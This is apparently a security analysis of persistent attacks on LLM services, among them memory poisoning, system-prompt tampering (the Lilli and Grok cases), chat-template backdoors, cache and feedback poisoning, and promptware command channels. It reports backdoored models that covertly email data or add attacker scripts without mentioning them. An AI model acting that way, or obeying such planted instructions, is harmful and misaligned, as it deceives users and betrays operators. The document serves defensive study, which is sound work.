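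The researchers had to reconstruct some of the products' system prompts from leaked copies, so they also tried the attack on real websites. It worked in 24 of 25 cases each on ChatGPT and Claude, and in 22 of 25 on Kimi. They had picked these cases from attacks that had already succeeded in the laboratory, so the results show that those successes carry over to real products, but not how often a new attack would work.

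In *Hidden in Memory*, memories that promoted a brand affected an average of 41.5% of answers once loaded, even though half of the conversations were unrelated. That is much higher than the 6.8% success rate for preferences in the tests by Xie and colleagues. The results probably differ because Xie and colleagues planted a preference that competed with the agent's existing criteria, while the memories in *Hidden in Memory* described the brand as the user's own choice, which a personal assistant is supposed to respect. If so, a seller would do better to plant a false claim about what the customer wants than an instruction on how to rank products.

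### Companies that plant recommendations

Companies already try to do this to real users, a practice Microsoft calls AI recommendation poisoning. The main example is the "Summarize with AI" buttons mentioned earlier, whose prompts also include an instruction for the assistant to remember the company.

The prompts, more than 50 in all, came from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health, finance and legal services. All the companies were legitimate businesses, and one sold security products. Most of the published examples were instructions to treat a website as an authority, but the most aggressive ones contained complete advertising copy for the assistant to store. Free software can add such buttons to a website, and its makers advertise it as a way to get more citations from AI assistants.

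These figures count attempts, not successes. The researchers collected links from 60 days of email traffic, so they couldn't measure how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the note, or whether any later recommendation changed. Microsoft adds that it could no longer reproduce several previously reported behaviours in Copilot. The count of attempts is probably too low, because it leaves out buttons that nobody linked to in an email.

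Unlike the document attacks, this method delivers the prompt as the user's own message, which the assistant is meant to obey. Training a model to distrust instructions in documents would therefore not stop this method. The user could notice the extra request only by reading the prompt.

Microsoft also warns that an assistant that trusts a website may extend that trust to the comments below its articles, which anyone can write. It gives no example. If this did happen, a company's attempt at advertising would make it easier for outsiders to deceive its readers.

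### Poisoning a memory that many users share

Each victim has to click one of these buttons. But if all users share one memory, an attacker can reach the other users just by using the agent. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025) presents such an attack, called MINJA.

Suppose hospital staff use an agent that looks up patient records and keeps past questions and solutions as examples. The attacker, an ordinary user, asks about patient A and adds an explanation of why A's data is now under patient B's number. The agent looks up B and saves this solution. The attacker then repeats the question with shorter and shorter explanations, until the saved example looks like an ordinary question with a wrong lookup. When a doctor later asks about patient A, the agent retrieves the example, copies its approach and returns B's data.

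MINJA got its malicious records into memory more than 95% of the time and produced the wrong answer more than 70% of the time on most datasets. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, argue that these rates depend on idealised conditions, especially a nearly empty memory. They tested the attack on a health-record agent, first with an empty memory and then with six genuine records, two of which concerned the targeted patient.

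| Contents of the memory before the attack | Records retrieved per question | Wrong answers, GPT-4o-mini | Wrong answers, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 62% | 53% |
| Six genuine records | 3 | 6% | 0% |
| Six genuine records | 5 | 20% | 13% |
| Six genuine records | 10 | 38% | 27% |

With GPT-4o-mini, genuine records displaced the malicious ones in retrieval. The agent retrieves the records most similar to the question, and genuine questions about the same patient were closer to it than the attacker's, which also mentioned another patient's number. Increasing the malicious questions from two to four made no significant difference. Llama-3.1-8B still accepted nearly all the malicious records but followed the pattern of the correct examples.

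Retrieving more records helped the attacker. When the agent retrieved ten records, it loaded its entire memory of six genuine and four malicious records. The attack on GPT-4o-mini then succeeded 38% of the time, well below the 62% with an empty memory. Correct examples therefore seem to protect the agent both by keeping malicious records out of the input and by outweighing those that get in.

Sunil and colleagues expect the attack to be even harder in a real hospital, whose system may hold millions of records. This is plausible, but their experiment used only one pair of patients, one question and two old models. The agent also measured similarity by counting the letters that differ between two texts, while many current systems compare meanings. A large memory helps against the attack only if it contains correct records about the patient in question, so it doesn't help with a patient nobody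 has asked about before.

A later study, *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026), found that attacks can work well on a memory that is already in use. The researchers tested personal assistants that process incoming emails and calendar invitations on their own. Each assistant first built up memories from five simulated working days. The researchers then sent it a single email or invitation with false information, for example that a colleague's email address had changed. Later, the user asked for something ordinary, such as sending that colleague a message.

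They tried 16 such scenarios on five designs of agent memory, each with four models. The assistants stored the false information about 98% of the time, and the average activation rate was about 60%. The two designs that rewrite information before saving it sometimes lost the malicious part, but the other three stored it every time.

A store full of genuine memories seems to protect against a false example that contradicts them, but much less against a false update. In the hospital experiment, genuine records showed the correct way to look up the patient. In the office experiment, an older memory of the colleague's address offers little protection, because addresses change and an assistant ought to prefer the newer one. Torres and colleagues also had their attacker word the message to resemble the user's likely requests, which makes retrieval more likely.

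Torres and colleagues also call MINJA's assumptions impractical because an outsider would need the user's password to talk to the agent. That is true of a personal assistant, but every authorized user can talk to an agent with a shared memory. If the retailer replaced its separate customer memories with a shared one, any customer could try to mislead the others through it.

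## Changes to system prompts and other settings that reach every user

In the earlier example, the seller's false notes remained saved for 600 customers. If each customer talks to the retailer's assistant once a month, the notes enter 600 conversations a month. An altered system prompt would enter 600 conversations in under nine minutes, and would keep entering new ones until somebody restored the original.

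The system prompt is also a more reliable place for a planted instruction, because the software always loads it and developers train models to give it priority. The hard part for the attacker is getting permission to change it.

### System prompt poisoning

Security researchers call this attack system prompt poisoning. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) credit Guo and Cai with showing that an attacker who controls a model's deployment can lastingly change its behaviour through the system prompt alone. The attacker could edit the operator's stored prompt or intercept it on the way to the model. They could also publish an app with a malicious prompt built in, or a software library that rewrites the prompts of developers who install it.

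The simplest change is to add a plain instruction. For example, an attacker might add a line to a code-review program's system prompt stating that the code contains no vulnerabilities. Models are expected to follow their system prompts, so it isn't surprising that such instructions worked in Guo and Cai's experiments on every model and task tested, including spam detection and logic questions.

An attacker can make a less obvious change by corrupting the worked examples that many system prompts contain. If a prompt for rating the mood of messages gives low scores to cheerful messages about the weather, the model tends to score similar messages too low. The effect can spread within a session. After the model gives a low score to a message about a picnic on a sunny day, it may do the same to one that mentions only the picnic. Corrupted examples affect fewer users than a plain instruction, because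 they mostly affect messages that resemble them.

The attacker can also corrupt the reasoning in the examples while leaving the answers correct. In the experiments, one example compares 9.7 with 9.8 and another compares 10.11 with 10.22. Both reach the right answer, but by treating the digits after the decimal point as whole numbers. A model that copies this method will conclude that 7.18 is greater than 7.8, because 18 is greater than 8. An employee who checks only the answers in the prompt would find no errors.

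Corrupted reasoning usually worked on models that answer directly, such as GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-V3. It worked moderately well on large reasoning models, which often found the correct steps, detected the conflict with the examples and didn't readily settle on an answer. It worked poorly on a smaller reasoning model, apparently because that model couldn't fully follow the corrupted method.

Users could do little about the errors. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 to think step by step, it still followed the corrupted method. It compared numbers correctly only if the user spelled out the right procedure, which few people would do when they just want an answer. In code review, hints about possible kinds of vulnerability didn't prevent the errors.

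The main results grade each combination of method, model and task as highly, partly or not effective, so they are more useful for ranking methods than for estimating damage. The formal definition of the attack is also too broad, because it counts any change in the model's output. An employee who corrects the returns policy in the retailer's system prompt also changes the output, and a model's answers vary somewhat even when nobody changes anything. A better definition would require the change to serve the attacker's aim and to exceed this normal variation.

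### McKinsey's assistant Lilli

In March 2026, the security company CodeWall showed how an outsider might get the necessary access. *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* describes how CodeWall's AI agent broke into the database of Lilli, an internal assistant at the consulting firm McKinsey, on February 28 without a password or inside knowledge. McKinsey's more than 40,000 employees send Lilli over 500,000 prompts a month.

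The agent first found public documentation for more than 200 of Lilli's API endpoints. Twenty-two of them didn't require a login, and one of these saved users' searches to the database. The software passed the search terms safely, as values in a parameterised query, but it copied the field names straight into the database command. This let the agent insert its own database commands through the field names, a form of SQL injection. After fifteen attempts guided by the database's error messages, it began to receive real data. CodeWall says the whole process took two hours, and its founder, Paul Price, told The Stack that it cost $20 in AI usage.

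CodeWall says that it gained write access as well, and that Lilli's system prompts were in the same database. An attacker could have rewritten them with a single command. CodeWall and McKinsey addressed rather different questions in public:

| Question | CodeWall's account | McKinsey's statement |
|---|---|---|
| Was there a flaw? | Yes, with 27 findings in all | Yes, fixed within hours |
| Did outsiders get at the data? | 46.5 million chat messages were accessible | No evidence that anyone accessed client data or confidential client information |
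| Could an outsider change the prompts? | Yes | Not addressed |
| Did anyone change them? | No change reported | Not addressed |

McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026), which relies on an investigation supported by an outside forensics firm, addresses whether anyone read client information but not whether anyone altered the assistant. CodeWall says it limited its testing to what it needed to confirm the flaws. The Lilli case is therefore evidence that prompts can be exposed to outsiders, but not that anyone has used such access to mislead employees.

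In *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform* (2026), security analyst Edward Kiledjian considers the flaw credible but the claimed scope unproven. CodeWall published no screenshots or other proof, and did not clearly distinguish data the agent could have reached from data it retrieved. CodeWall also sells this kind of testing. However, Price told The Stack that McKinsey's staff read and amended the post before publication, which would have given them a chance to object to the claim about prompts.

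The number of prompts is less certain than later reports suggest. CodeWall counted 95 "configs" for 12 types of model, which included both system prompts and model settings. It listed these configs among its findings beyond the database, and said separately that the prompts were in the database. Wharton's *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (Jon Iwry, 2026) describes them as 95 writable system prompts. The exact number matters little for the risk, since an attacker would need to change only one widely used prompt.

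### An ordinary break-in with a different consequence

Several security specialists object to calling this incident an attack on AI. The missing login checks and the SQL injection are old problems in web software, and the agent did not have to manipulate the model. Kiledjian calls it a conventional application-security failure.

D'Angelo, in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure*, agrees about the entry point but argues that the AI system changed the impact. If a company stores its prompts, retrieval settings and access rules as editable database rows, anyone who can write to the database can change how the assistant behaves without releasing new code.

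Both points seem right. The objection is useful for prevention, because McKinsey could have stopped this attack with ordinary measures and without a better model. But the harm from the same break-in also depends on what the intruder changes. A falsified sales figure misleads the people who read it, while a rewritten system prompt can influence answers on every subject. At Lilli's reported volume, the new prompt would affect about 17,000 requests a day.

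The repair is also different, because shutting an attacker out does not undo changes to a prompt. McKinsey closed the unprotected addresses on March 2, a day after CodeWall's first email. If an attacker had already rewritten a prompt, the new version would have stayed in place, and staff would also have had to compare the prompts with copies they knew to be good. Iwry therefore recommends that companies check their prompts for unauthorised changes, keep earlier versions, and ask after a break-in whether the assistant's behaviour was altered.

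CodeWall says a modified prompt "leaves no log trail". Kiledjian considers this too absolute because many databases can record who changed what. The retailer's chance of noticing such a change therefore depends partly on whether someone has turned on this logging and reads the logs.

### The unauthorised change to Grok

A change to a system prompt reached the public in May 2025 through Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok replies to users' posts on the social network X, and on May 14 it began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) describes one such reply, to a baseball podcast that had asked for a player's statistics.

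xAI said in a statement quoted by 404 Media that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time. The change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025), the company also said that the change had bypassed its prompt review process, and promised further checks on employees' ability to edit prompts.

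*xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* reports that the person responsible was an xAI employee whom the company did not name. Grok's replies to users described the instructions it had been given, but a chatbot's description of its own prompt is weak evidence because it may be fabricated. The employee's motive is unknown.

X users noticed the problem. 404 Media reported that it lasted a few hours, and Grok appeared normal the next day, so the exposure time (from planting the change until somebody finds it and removes it everywhere) was probably under a day. A similar change to the retailer's system prompt would enter about 17,000 conversations in four hours.

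Users noticed quickly because Grok's replies were unrelated to their questions and appeared in public. If an employee told the retailer's assistant to recommend one brand of kettle slightly more often, each customer would see a plausible recommendation in a private chat and could not compare it with anyone else's. The Grok case shows how quickly an altered prompt takes effect, but it is weak evidence of how long a careful alteration would last.

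### Publishing the prompt

After the incident, xAI published Grok's system prompts on GitHub and promised to keep them up to date. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) describes a similar case three months earlier, in which a changed prompt made Grok suppress answers about Musk and Donald Trump spreading disinformation. xAI again blamed an unnamed employee.

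Publishing system prompts lets outsiders check for changes, but only if the published text matches what the model receives. In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic replies. xAI blamed a faulty update to the software that prepares Grok's input, and NDTV's *We deeply apologise* reports that the update was active for 16 hours. By xAI's account, this was an error, not an attack. The programmer Simon Willison found that an instruction xAI blamed for the replies did not appear in the history of the published prompts. Staff were updating the published prompts by hand, and Willison recommended that xAI publish each new prompt automatically when it goes into use.

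To detect tampering, an operator has to examine the final input to the model as well as the file where employees edit the prompt, because software can add text in between. If the model was downloaded, some of that software may have come with it from a stranger.

### Chat templates that come with a model

A chat template is a small program that arranges the system prompt, the user's messages and the model's replies in the format the model learned in training. It runs each time the model produces an answer. GGUF, a popular file format for compressed open-weight models, stores the template in the same file as the weights. Volunteers make many GGUF files.

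Fogel and colleagues showed that such a volunteer could plant a backdoor without changing the weights. Let m be the conversation, T(m) the text that the original template produces, and p the attacker's hidden instruction. The altered template T′ produces

- T′(m) = p followed by T(m), if the user's latest message contains the trigger phrase
- T′(m) = T(m), otherwise

This attack resembles Virtual Prompt Injection, in which a poisoned model acts as if the user had typed an extra instruction. Here the instruction is actually in the input, ahead of the operator's system prompt. It will appear in the retailer's logs if they record the input after the template has run, but not if they record only the customers' messages.

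The researchers tested 18 models from seven families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. When a question ended with a request to answer precisely, the altered template added an instruction to give plausible wrong answers. Average accuracy on simple factual questions fell from 90% to 15%. Without that request, or with the original template, accuracy stayed within about two percentage points of normal. The wrong answers were fluent. When asked what Nikola Tesla's father had wanted his son to become, one model answered a doctor, but the correct answer is a priest.

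Another altered template told the models to include a web address of the attacker's choice. On average, they did so in 90% of answers when the address was visible, 81% when it was in a hidden comment, and 67% when they had to encode it. These rates are high because the models were trained to follow instructions. A model that follows its operator's prompt more faithfully may be easier to control through a template.

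In most of these tests, the researchers added the trigger phrase themselves, so the results don't show how often real users would type it. A test with a shopping agent is better evidence on this point because its trigger was a pair of labels that appear on an ordinary checkout form. In all four trials that reached the checkout, the agent sent the test customer's card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase as normal. It sent nothing in three trials that did not reach the checkout.

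In a test with a programming agent, a developer's request to make a web application ready for release triggered the attack. The agent improved the application but also added a link to a script on the attacker's server, without mentioning it. The script ran whenever someone later opened the application, so one altered template could harm people who had never used the model.

The attack was less reliable on standard agent tests. On one set, it succeeded 61% of the time with Mistral-8B and 69% with GPT-OSS-20B, but only 19% with Qwen3-8B, which often kept to the user's task or ran out of tokens while reasoning. On a second set, a warning in the prompt cut the success rate with Mistral-8B from 83% to 36%, although it also made the agent much worse at its proper task. Fogel and colleagues therefore go too far when they say the attack bypassed every defence they tested.

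The altered files passed all the automatic security scans on Hugging Face. In April 2026, the site held over 1.8 million GGUF files but only 3,130 different templates. Checking the templates against the model developers' originals might therefore be practical, even though nobody could inspect every file by hand.

*BadTemplate* (2026) presents a similar attack, in which the template inserts a backdoor instruction into the system prompt. The two studies show fairly clearly that the method works, but neither is evidence that criminals have used it.

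Fogel and colleagues list surviving a restart of the model as an advantage of template backdoors over attacks on the system prompt. That is true if the attacker interferes with the prompt only while the service is running, but a prompt rewritten in a database, as Lilli's could have been, would survive a restart too. A template backdoor also survives further training if the operator keeps the template, since training changes only the weights. To remove it, the operator has to replace the template with the developer's original.

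### Answers stored for other users

Some services save money by reusing answers from a semantic cache, which stores each answer with a list of numbers representing the meaning of the question. When a new question is close enough in meaning to an old one, the service returns the stored answer without running the model in full.

If all users share the cache, an attacker can plant an answer that other users will receive. *From Similarity to Vulnerability*, a January 2026 paper, describes how the attacker writes a question whose numerical representation nearly matches that of an ordinary question but which makes the model give a harmful answer. The service stores that answer and returns it to customers who later ask the ordinary question. The attacker changes nothing else in the cache and may have stopped using the service by then.

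The cache has to give similar questions similar numbers so that it can recognise when two customers ask the same thing in different words, but this also makes it easier for an attacker to construct a match. A cache that accepted only identical wording would be much safer but would save less money.

*LaCache* (2026) proposes a second check, in which the service generates the first few words of a fresh answer to a new question and compares them with the start of the stored answer. The service reuses the stored answer only if both the questions and the beginnings of the answers match. Under two assumptions about how answers differ, the paper proves that this check detects, with high probability, any attack whose answer has a clearly different meaning from the correct one. The check might still miss a harmful answer that differs from the correct one only in a kettle's voltage, because most of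 the meaning would be the same.

A planted answer reaches fewer people than an altered system prompt, since only customers who ask a matching question receive it. It also disappears when the service clears the cache or the entry expires. The retailer could give each customer a separate cache, but caching would then save little, because most people don't ask the same question twice.

### Votes that change the model

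Many chatbots let users rate an answer with a thumbs up or down. If the developer trains the model on these ratings, one user's votes can affect the answers everyone gets. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that a single ordinary user can do this deliberately.

The attack exploits the randomness in a model's answers. The attacker writes a prompt that sometimes produces the answer they want and sometimes another one, then upvotes the first and downvotes the second. Later training on these votes makes the model more likely to give the favoured answer to other people. Researchers used the attack to teach models invented facts and false financial news, and to make them write less secure code.

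The retailer's customers can't write the assistant's side of the chats used for fine-tuning, but votes would let them influence which of its answers the next version is trained to imitate. The votes would have no effect until the retailer trained on them, and deleting them after that would not undo the effect, as with other poisoned training data.

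## How much control the attacker keeps after deployment

An attacker who votes for false answers loses control of the attack once the developer has trained a model on those votes. If the attacker instead gets an assistant to look up new instructions every morning, they can change those instructions at any time. Both attacks continue without further interaction with the service, but defenders have to look for them in different places.

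The payload of an attack is the harmful behaviour, such as giving a slanted answer or stealing a file. After planting the attack, the attacker can keep one of four degrees of control over the payload.

| Control the attacker keeps | What the attacker gains | What the attacker must keep running | Traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: a fixed payload runs by itself | Harm that continues without further work | Nothing, or a mailbox if the payload sends out data | The planted element and its effects |
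| Choice of moment: the attacker holds the trigger | Can pick the time and check that the backdoor still works | A way to enter the trigger, such as a customer account | The trigger, in the log of each use |
| Choice of content: the planted element fetches new orders | Can change the aim after planting | A page or server at a known address | Repeated requests to that address |
| Full remote operation: ordinary malware | Can use the machine almost as its owner would | A server, and somebody to operate it | Network connections, new login keys, changed startup settings |

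A backdoor triggered by a date gives the attacker no control after deployment, because they choose the date before planting the backdoor and can't postpone it.

### A fixed payload

In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada altered five open-weight models so that they insert malicious code when they work on particular software. These models don't contact anyone, so the victim has no connection to block, and an investigator can look for the attacker only by tracing where the model file came from.

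A fixed payload can also send out data. Kaplan (2026), in *The Mole in the Model*, trained a small Qwen model on about 200 invented examples, half ordinary conversations about pharmaceuticals and half containing confidential research data. When a researcher mentions such data while asking for help with a report, the model emails it to an address that Kaplan trained into the weights, then answers the question without mentioning the email. The email tool was a dummy and Kaplan reports no success rate, so this is evidence that the design can work, but not that it works reliably.

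A real attacker would have to keep open the mailbox that receives the model's emails. They couldn't tell the model to look for something else after deployment, and every copy of the model would contain the same email address. If the mail provider closed the mailbox, the model would go on sending emails that nobody received.

Some fixed payloads let the attacker break in later. According to Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*, the security researcher Katie Paxton-Fear needed ten poisoned examples, about an hour and less than $100 to make a model write code that lets outsiders run their own commands on the machine running it. The attacker would still have to find out which companies had put such code online, and any other intruder could use the same flaw.

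An attacker who no longer interacts with the service usually gets no feedback. Suppose a backdoor makes a retailer's assistant disparage a brand of kettle. If the retailer stops selling that brand, the backdoor no longer has any effect, and the attacker may never find out. If the attacker's own company later buys the brand, the assistant will keep disparaging it, and the attacker will have no way to stop it.

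### Choice of moment

Chaos Labs' *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day* describes a Qwen model that behaves normally until it receives a special phrase, then leaks sensitive data. The hypothetical victim runs the model on its own computers to protect its data, but offers it to the public as a chatbot. Running the model in-house does little to stop this attack, because the attacker can type the phrase into the public chatbot.

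Suppose a phrase makes the retailer's assistant issue the largest discount its tool allows. The attacker can wait for the Christmas rush, when a few thousand extra discounts are harder to notice. They can also try the phrase once beforehand to see whether the backdoor survived the latest update.

Each use of the backdoor leaves the trigger phrase in the chat logs, along with the account and time. If staff investigate an odd discount and find the phrase, they can search every other conversation for it and block it. The attacker therefore risks losing the backdoor with each use, and has a reason to save it for something valuable.

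### The promptware kill chain

To change the payload itself after planting, the attacker needs a command channel, a route for sending new instructions to the compromised system. Brodt and colleagues explain when this is possible. They treat prompt-based attacks as a kind of malware, which they call promptware, and divide them into seven stages:

1. Initial access: malicious instructions enter the model's input.
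2. Privilege escalation: the instructions get the model to do something it would normally refuse.
3. Reconnaissance: the model reveals which files, tools and accounts it can reach.
4. Persistence: the instructions get into a memory or document that the service will load again.
5. Command and control: the service fetches new instructions from the attacker.
6. Lateral movement: the attack spreads to other users, programs or devices.
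7. Actions on objective: the attack does its harm, such as stealing data.

Security specialists call such a sequence a kill chain because defenders can stop an attack by blocking any stage it depends on. Attacks can skip stages, and most skip command and control.

A command channel works only if something the attacker planted persists and keeps the service checking for new instructions. The service must also fetch untrusted content from outside, because that content carries the instructions.

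Let xₜ be a user's message at time t, p the planted text and M the model. The model's answer is then

- M(xₜ, p) with a fixed payload
- M(xₜ, p, oₜ) with a command channel, where oₜ is whatever the attacker has posted at the agreed address by time t

If the payload p is fixed, the attacker has to decide everything when writing it. With a command channel, p can be a short instruction to check a certain page, and the attacker can decide months later what harm to cause. Brodt and colleagues describe this as a change from a static threat to a "controllable trojan". Someone who finds p learns which page the instructions come from, but not what the next instruction will be.

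Brodt and colleagues say that the content must come from the internet, which is slightly too narrow. It can come from anything that the attacker can edit and the service reads. For example, a seller could get the retailer's assistant to save a note to always consult the seller's kettle page, and then give it new instructions by editing that page. The assistant would never leave the retailer's own systems.

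Of the 36 attacks that Brodt and colleagues list from February 2023 to January 2026, 17 show some form of persistence, but only ChatGPT ZombAI and Reprompt have a prompt-based command channel. Twenty-two attacks went through four or more stages. These include seven of the 12 attacks from 2024 and 15 of the 21 since then, but none of the three from 2023. The paper's abstract gives this total as at least 21 and its introduction as at least 15, but the list and the summary table both add up to 22. Brodt and colleagues chose prominent cases, many of them researchers' demonstrations, so the figures are a poor guide to how often criminals use these techniques.

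### ChatGPT ZombAI

In a talk at the Black Hat security conference, Greshake (2023) raised the possibility of controlling language models through fetched instructions and of infecting their memories. Embrace The Red's *AI Domination* describes how the security researcher Johann Rehberger combined the two in October 2024. When a user asked ChatGPT to read a GitHub page, the page planted a memory that made ChatGPT check GitHub for new instructions whenever the user started a conversation.

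ChatGPT cached web pages it had read, so it would have retrieved the same old command each time it visited a fixed address. Rehberger therefore had ChatGPT keep a counter in its memory and read the next numbered post. ChatGPT opened only sites that OpenAI considered safe, which included GitHub. GitHub doesn't let users see who has requested their pages, so Rehberger needed another permitted site to get data out. He found a cloud storage service whose customers can read their access logs.

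The attacker's orders could make ChatGPT use any of its tools. One order changed the user's name in ChatGPT's memory, and another made ChatGPT draw a picture based on false memories that earlier orders had planted.

Without new posts, ChatGPT would look for one that did not exist, but the false memories would remain as a fixed payload.

The attack also depended on other companies. GitHub could have deleted the posts, and OpenAI could have cut off every affected user at once by taking GitHub off its list. A fixed false memory can't be shut off centrally like this, so somebody has to delete it from each account.

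### Reprompt

The attack described in Varonis' *Reprompt* gave the attacker much better feedback. The victim clicked a link to Microsoft's Copilot website, and Copilot immediately ran a prompt contained in the link. Copilot then sent information to the researchers' server, which replied with the next request. In the demonstration, the server requested the time, the user's location, what Copilot knew about the user, and a summary of the last conversation.

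A real attacker could choose each question based on earlier answers. If the victim said they worked at a bank, the next question could be about the bank. The exchange continued even after the user closed the Copilot tab.

The link shows investigators which server Copilot will contact, but not what Copilot disclosed, because the later requests came from that server. Microsoft has fixed the flaw, which affected the personal version of Copilot but not Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for companies. In June 2026, Varonis reported a similar attack, SearchLeak, on Copilot's enterprise search.

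Reprompt fits the persistence requirement only loosely. Brodt and colleagues define persistence as surviving across sessions, but they record Reprompt's as lasting one session. A command channel evidently needs only something that stays active between commands. An operator who clears all memories between sessions could therefore still face a command channel within a long session.

### Models that carry only an address

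Some backdoored models contain the address of a payload instead of the payload itself. For example, Zeng and colleagues and Hu and colleagues backdoored models with a command to download and run a program.

The weights fix the trigger and the address, but the attacker can still change what is at the address. They could leave a harmless program there while security companies examine the model, replace it once the model is popular, and send different programs to different victims. The attacker also learns from each download that somebody is running the model, and roughly where. The experiments tested only whether the models issued the command, so these steps are an inference from the design, though they require nothing unusual.

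Criminals have already used this arrangement in a model repository, putting the address in a script instead of the weights. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a copy of an OpenAI model's page with instructions to run a script to start the model. On Windows, the script fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it. The command installed a program that stole browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. The attackers could change the command without touching the repository.

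The repository recorded about 244,000 downloads within 18 hours, though the attackers may have inflated the number to make the repository look trustworthy. Hugging Face then disabled access. Investigators found six more repositories with a similar script, and the security company HiddenLayer saw the attackers' server distributing another malicious program. The shared script and server helped investigators link these parts of the operation. Linking them would have been harder if each model had carried a separate fixed payload.

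The attacker also can't change an address in copies that people have already downloaded. If somebody shuts down the site at that address, all those copies lose contact at once.

### Full remote operation

If an agent can run programs, an attacker has little reason to keep sending orders through the model. Brodt and colleagues note that several attacks, including ones on Claude's computer-use feature and the coding agent Devin, used a prompt only to install ordinary remote-control malware on the machine. Replacing the model or clearing its memory would not remove that malware.

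Restricting an agent to a list of permitted sites makes it harder for an attacker to keep control of it, but only if outsiders can't get an address on that list. Embrace The Red's *Turning ChatGPT Codex Into A ZombAI Agent* describes an attack on OpenAI's coding agent Codex, whose preset list of 71 permitted domains included azure.com. Anyone can rent a computer in Microsoft's Azure cloud and give it an address ending in azure.com. In an attack on Salesforce's Agentforce, researchers showed that an outsider could buy a permitted domain for $5 because its owner had let it expire.

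AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* reports that text planted in a code library led Claude Code and Codex to run an attacker's program while they were checking the library for security flaws. The tools were using recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

An attacker can also bypass the model completely. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) describes a tampered copy of the extension that connects Claude Code to programmers' editors. The copy was available to users of the editor Cursor for about 11 hours on October 29, 2026, and affected at most 5,000 of them. As soon as the editor loaded the extension, the malicious code ran, added the attacker's login key to the computer, connected to the attacker's server, and set itself to restart after a reboot.

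The code also sent the attacker the names, but not the values, of up to 40 settings that looked like passwords or access keys. The attacker could use this list to decide which computers to enter first, whereas a fixed payload would have treated them all alike.

This much control leaves many traces. When the connection failed, the malware retried about every 60 seconds, or up to 1,440 times a day from each computer. Anyone who inspects an infected computer can also find the new key and the changed startup settings. Removing the extension from the marketplace after 11 hours stopped new infections, but the attacker could still access computers already infected until somebody cleaned them.

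The attack also depended on the victims' settings. On many Macs, a bug kept the code from turning on the service that accepts remote logins, so the key was useless unless the user had turned that service on.

### Absence or control

An attacker who stays connected after deployment can correct mistakes, which an absent attacker can't do, but defenders can cut the connection. Which option is better for the attacker depends on how quickly a fixed payload would become useless and how quickly someone would notice the connection.

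Suppose a fixed payload has a chance d of stopping each day, because staff find it, replace the model or drop the product it concerns. If it slants v answers a day, it will slant about v/d in total. A connected attack that slants w answers a day, and has a chance c of stopping each day, will slant about w/c. The connected attack does more harm only if

w/c > v/d

For example, the kettle backdoor slants 120 answers a day. If it has a 0.2% chance of stopping each day, it lasts 500 days on average and slants 60,000 answers. A connected attacker might slant 360 a day by switching to whatever product customers are asking about. If the retailer has a 2% chance of noticing and blocking the connection each day, the attack lasts 50 days on average and slants 18,000 answers. To match the fixed backdoor's total, the connected attacker would have to slant 1,200 a day.

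These probabilities are invented. For some aims, the number of affected answers also hardly matters. A thief who wants one particular contract may do better by choosing where to look for 50 days than by relying on a payload that searches for the wrong word for 500. An attacker can also combine the two approaches, for example by using a command channel to plant false memories that remain after somebody blocks the channel.

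### Threat models that miss one of the two

Cutting off the attacker's access after a break-in does not remove a fixed payload from the weights or from customers' notes. The retailer's staff might close the seller's account, change the passwords, block the server's address and wrongly conclude that the incident is over. The payload needs none of these, so the assistant keeps giving slanted answers. Blocking a command channel also leaves in place the note that tells the assistant to look for orders, and that note will work again if the attacker gets control of another page it mentions.

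Staff can also make the mistake of assuming that the payload is fixed. They might find a suspicious download command in a model's output, run it on an isolated computer, see that it fetches a harmless program, and approve the model. The result applies only to the program at the address that day. A false memory that only tells the assistant to check a web page can look equally harmless. To judge either one, staff need to find out who can change the content at the address and what the assistant's permissions allow it to do.

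## Why planted attacks are hard to detect and remove

A planted attack can be hard to detect but easy to remove, or the reverse. A false line in a system prompt may go unnoticed for months, although an employee can delete it in a minute. If a backdoor makes a model produce gibberish, the problem is obvious the first time somebody triggers it, but the operator may need months to replace the model.

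### Filters, rate limits and bans

Operators usually defend a chatbot at the point where users' messages come in. A filter scores each message for signs of attack, a rate limit caps the number of messages per account, and staff ban accounts that misbehave. These measures work best against an attacker who has to keep trying. GPT-Red's direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded about 0.05% of the time. At that rate, an attacker would need about 2,000 attempts per success, and the retailer could easily notice an account that made that many.

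These measures don't work against the kettle backdoor. About 300 customers a day ask about the brand, and 120 of them get a slanted answer. Their messages are ordinary questions from accounts in good standing, so there is no instruction to filter out, and banning the senders would punish the victims instead of the attacker.

Filters built for prompt injection also tend to miss backdoor triggers. *Token by Token, Compromised* (2026) tested several scanners on such triggers for models that handle images as well as text. Two prompt-injection classifiers detected almost none of them, because a trigger doesn't tell the model to do anything. A gibberish scanner flagged 70% of the prompts in which look-alike characters replaced normal letters, but almost none of those in which the trigger was an inserted word.

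The retailer has a better chance of detecting the attack if it examines the assistant's answers. If staff counted negative answers by brand, they would notice within days that 40% of the answers about one brand of kettle were negative. But they would have to think of counting by brand, and testing similar subjects may not reveal the attack. The model that Yan and colleagues poisoned was negative about Joe Biden in 44.5% of its answers but about Kamala Harris in only 1.5%. Its answers about Donald Trump were negative 36% of the time, compared with 35.5% for the clean model.

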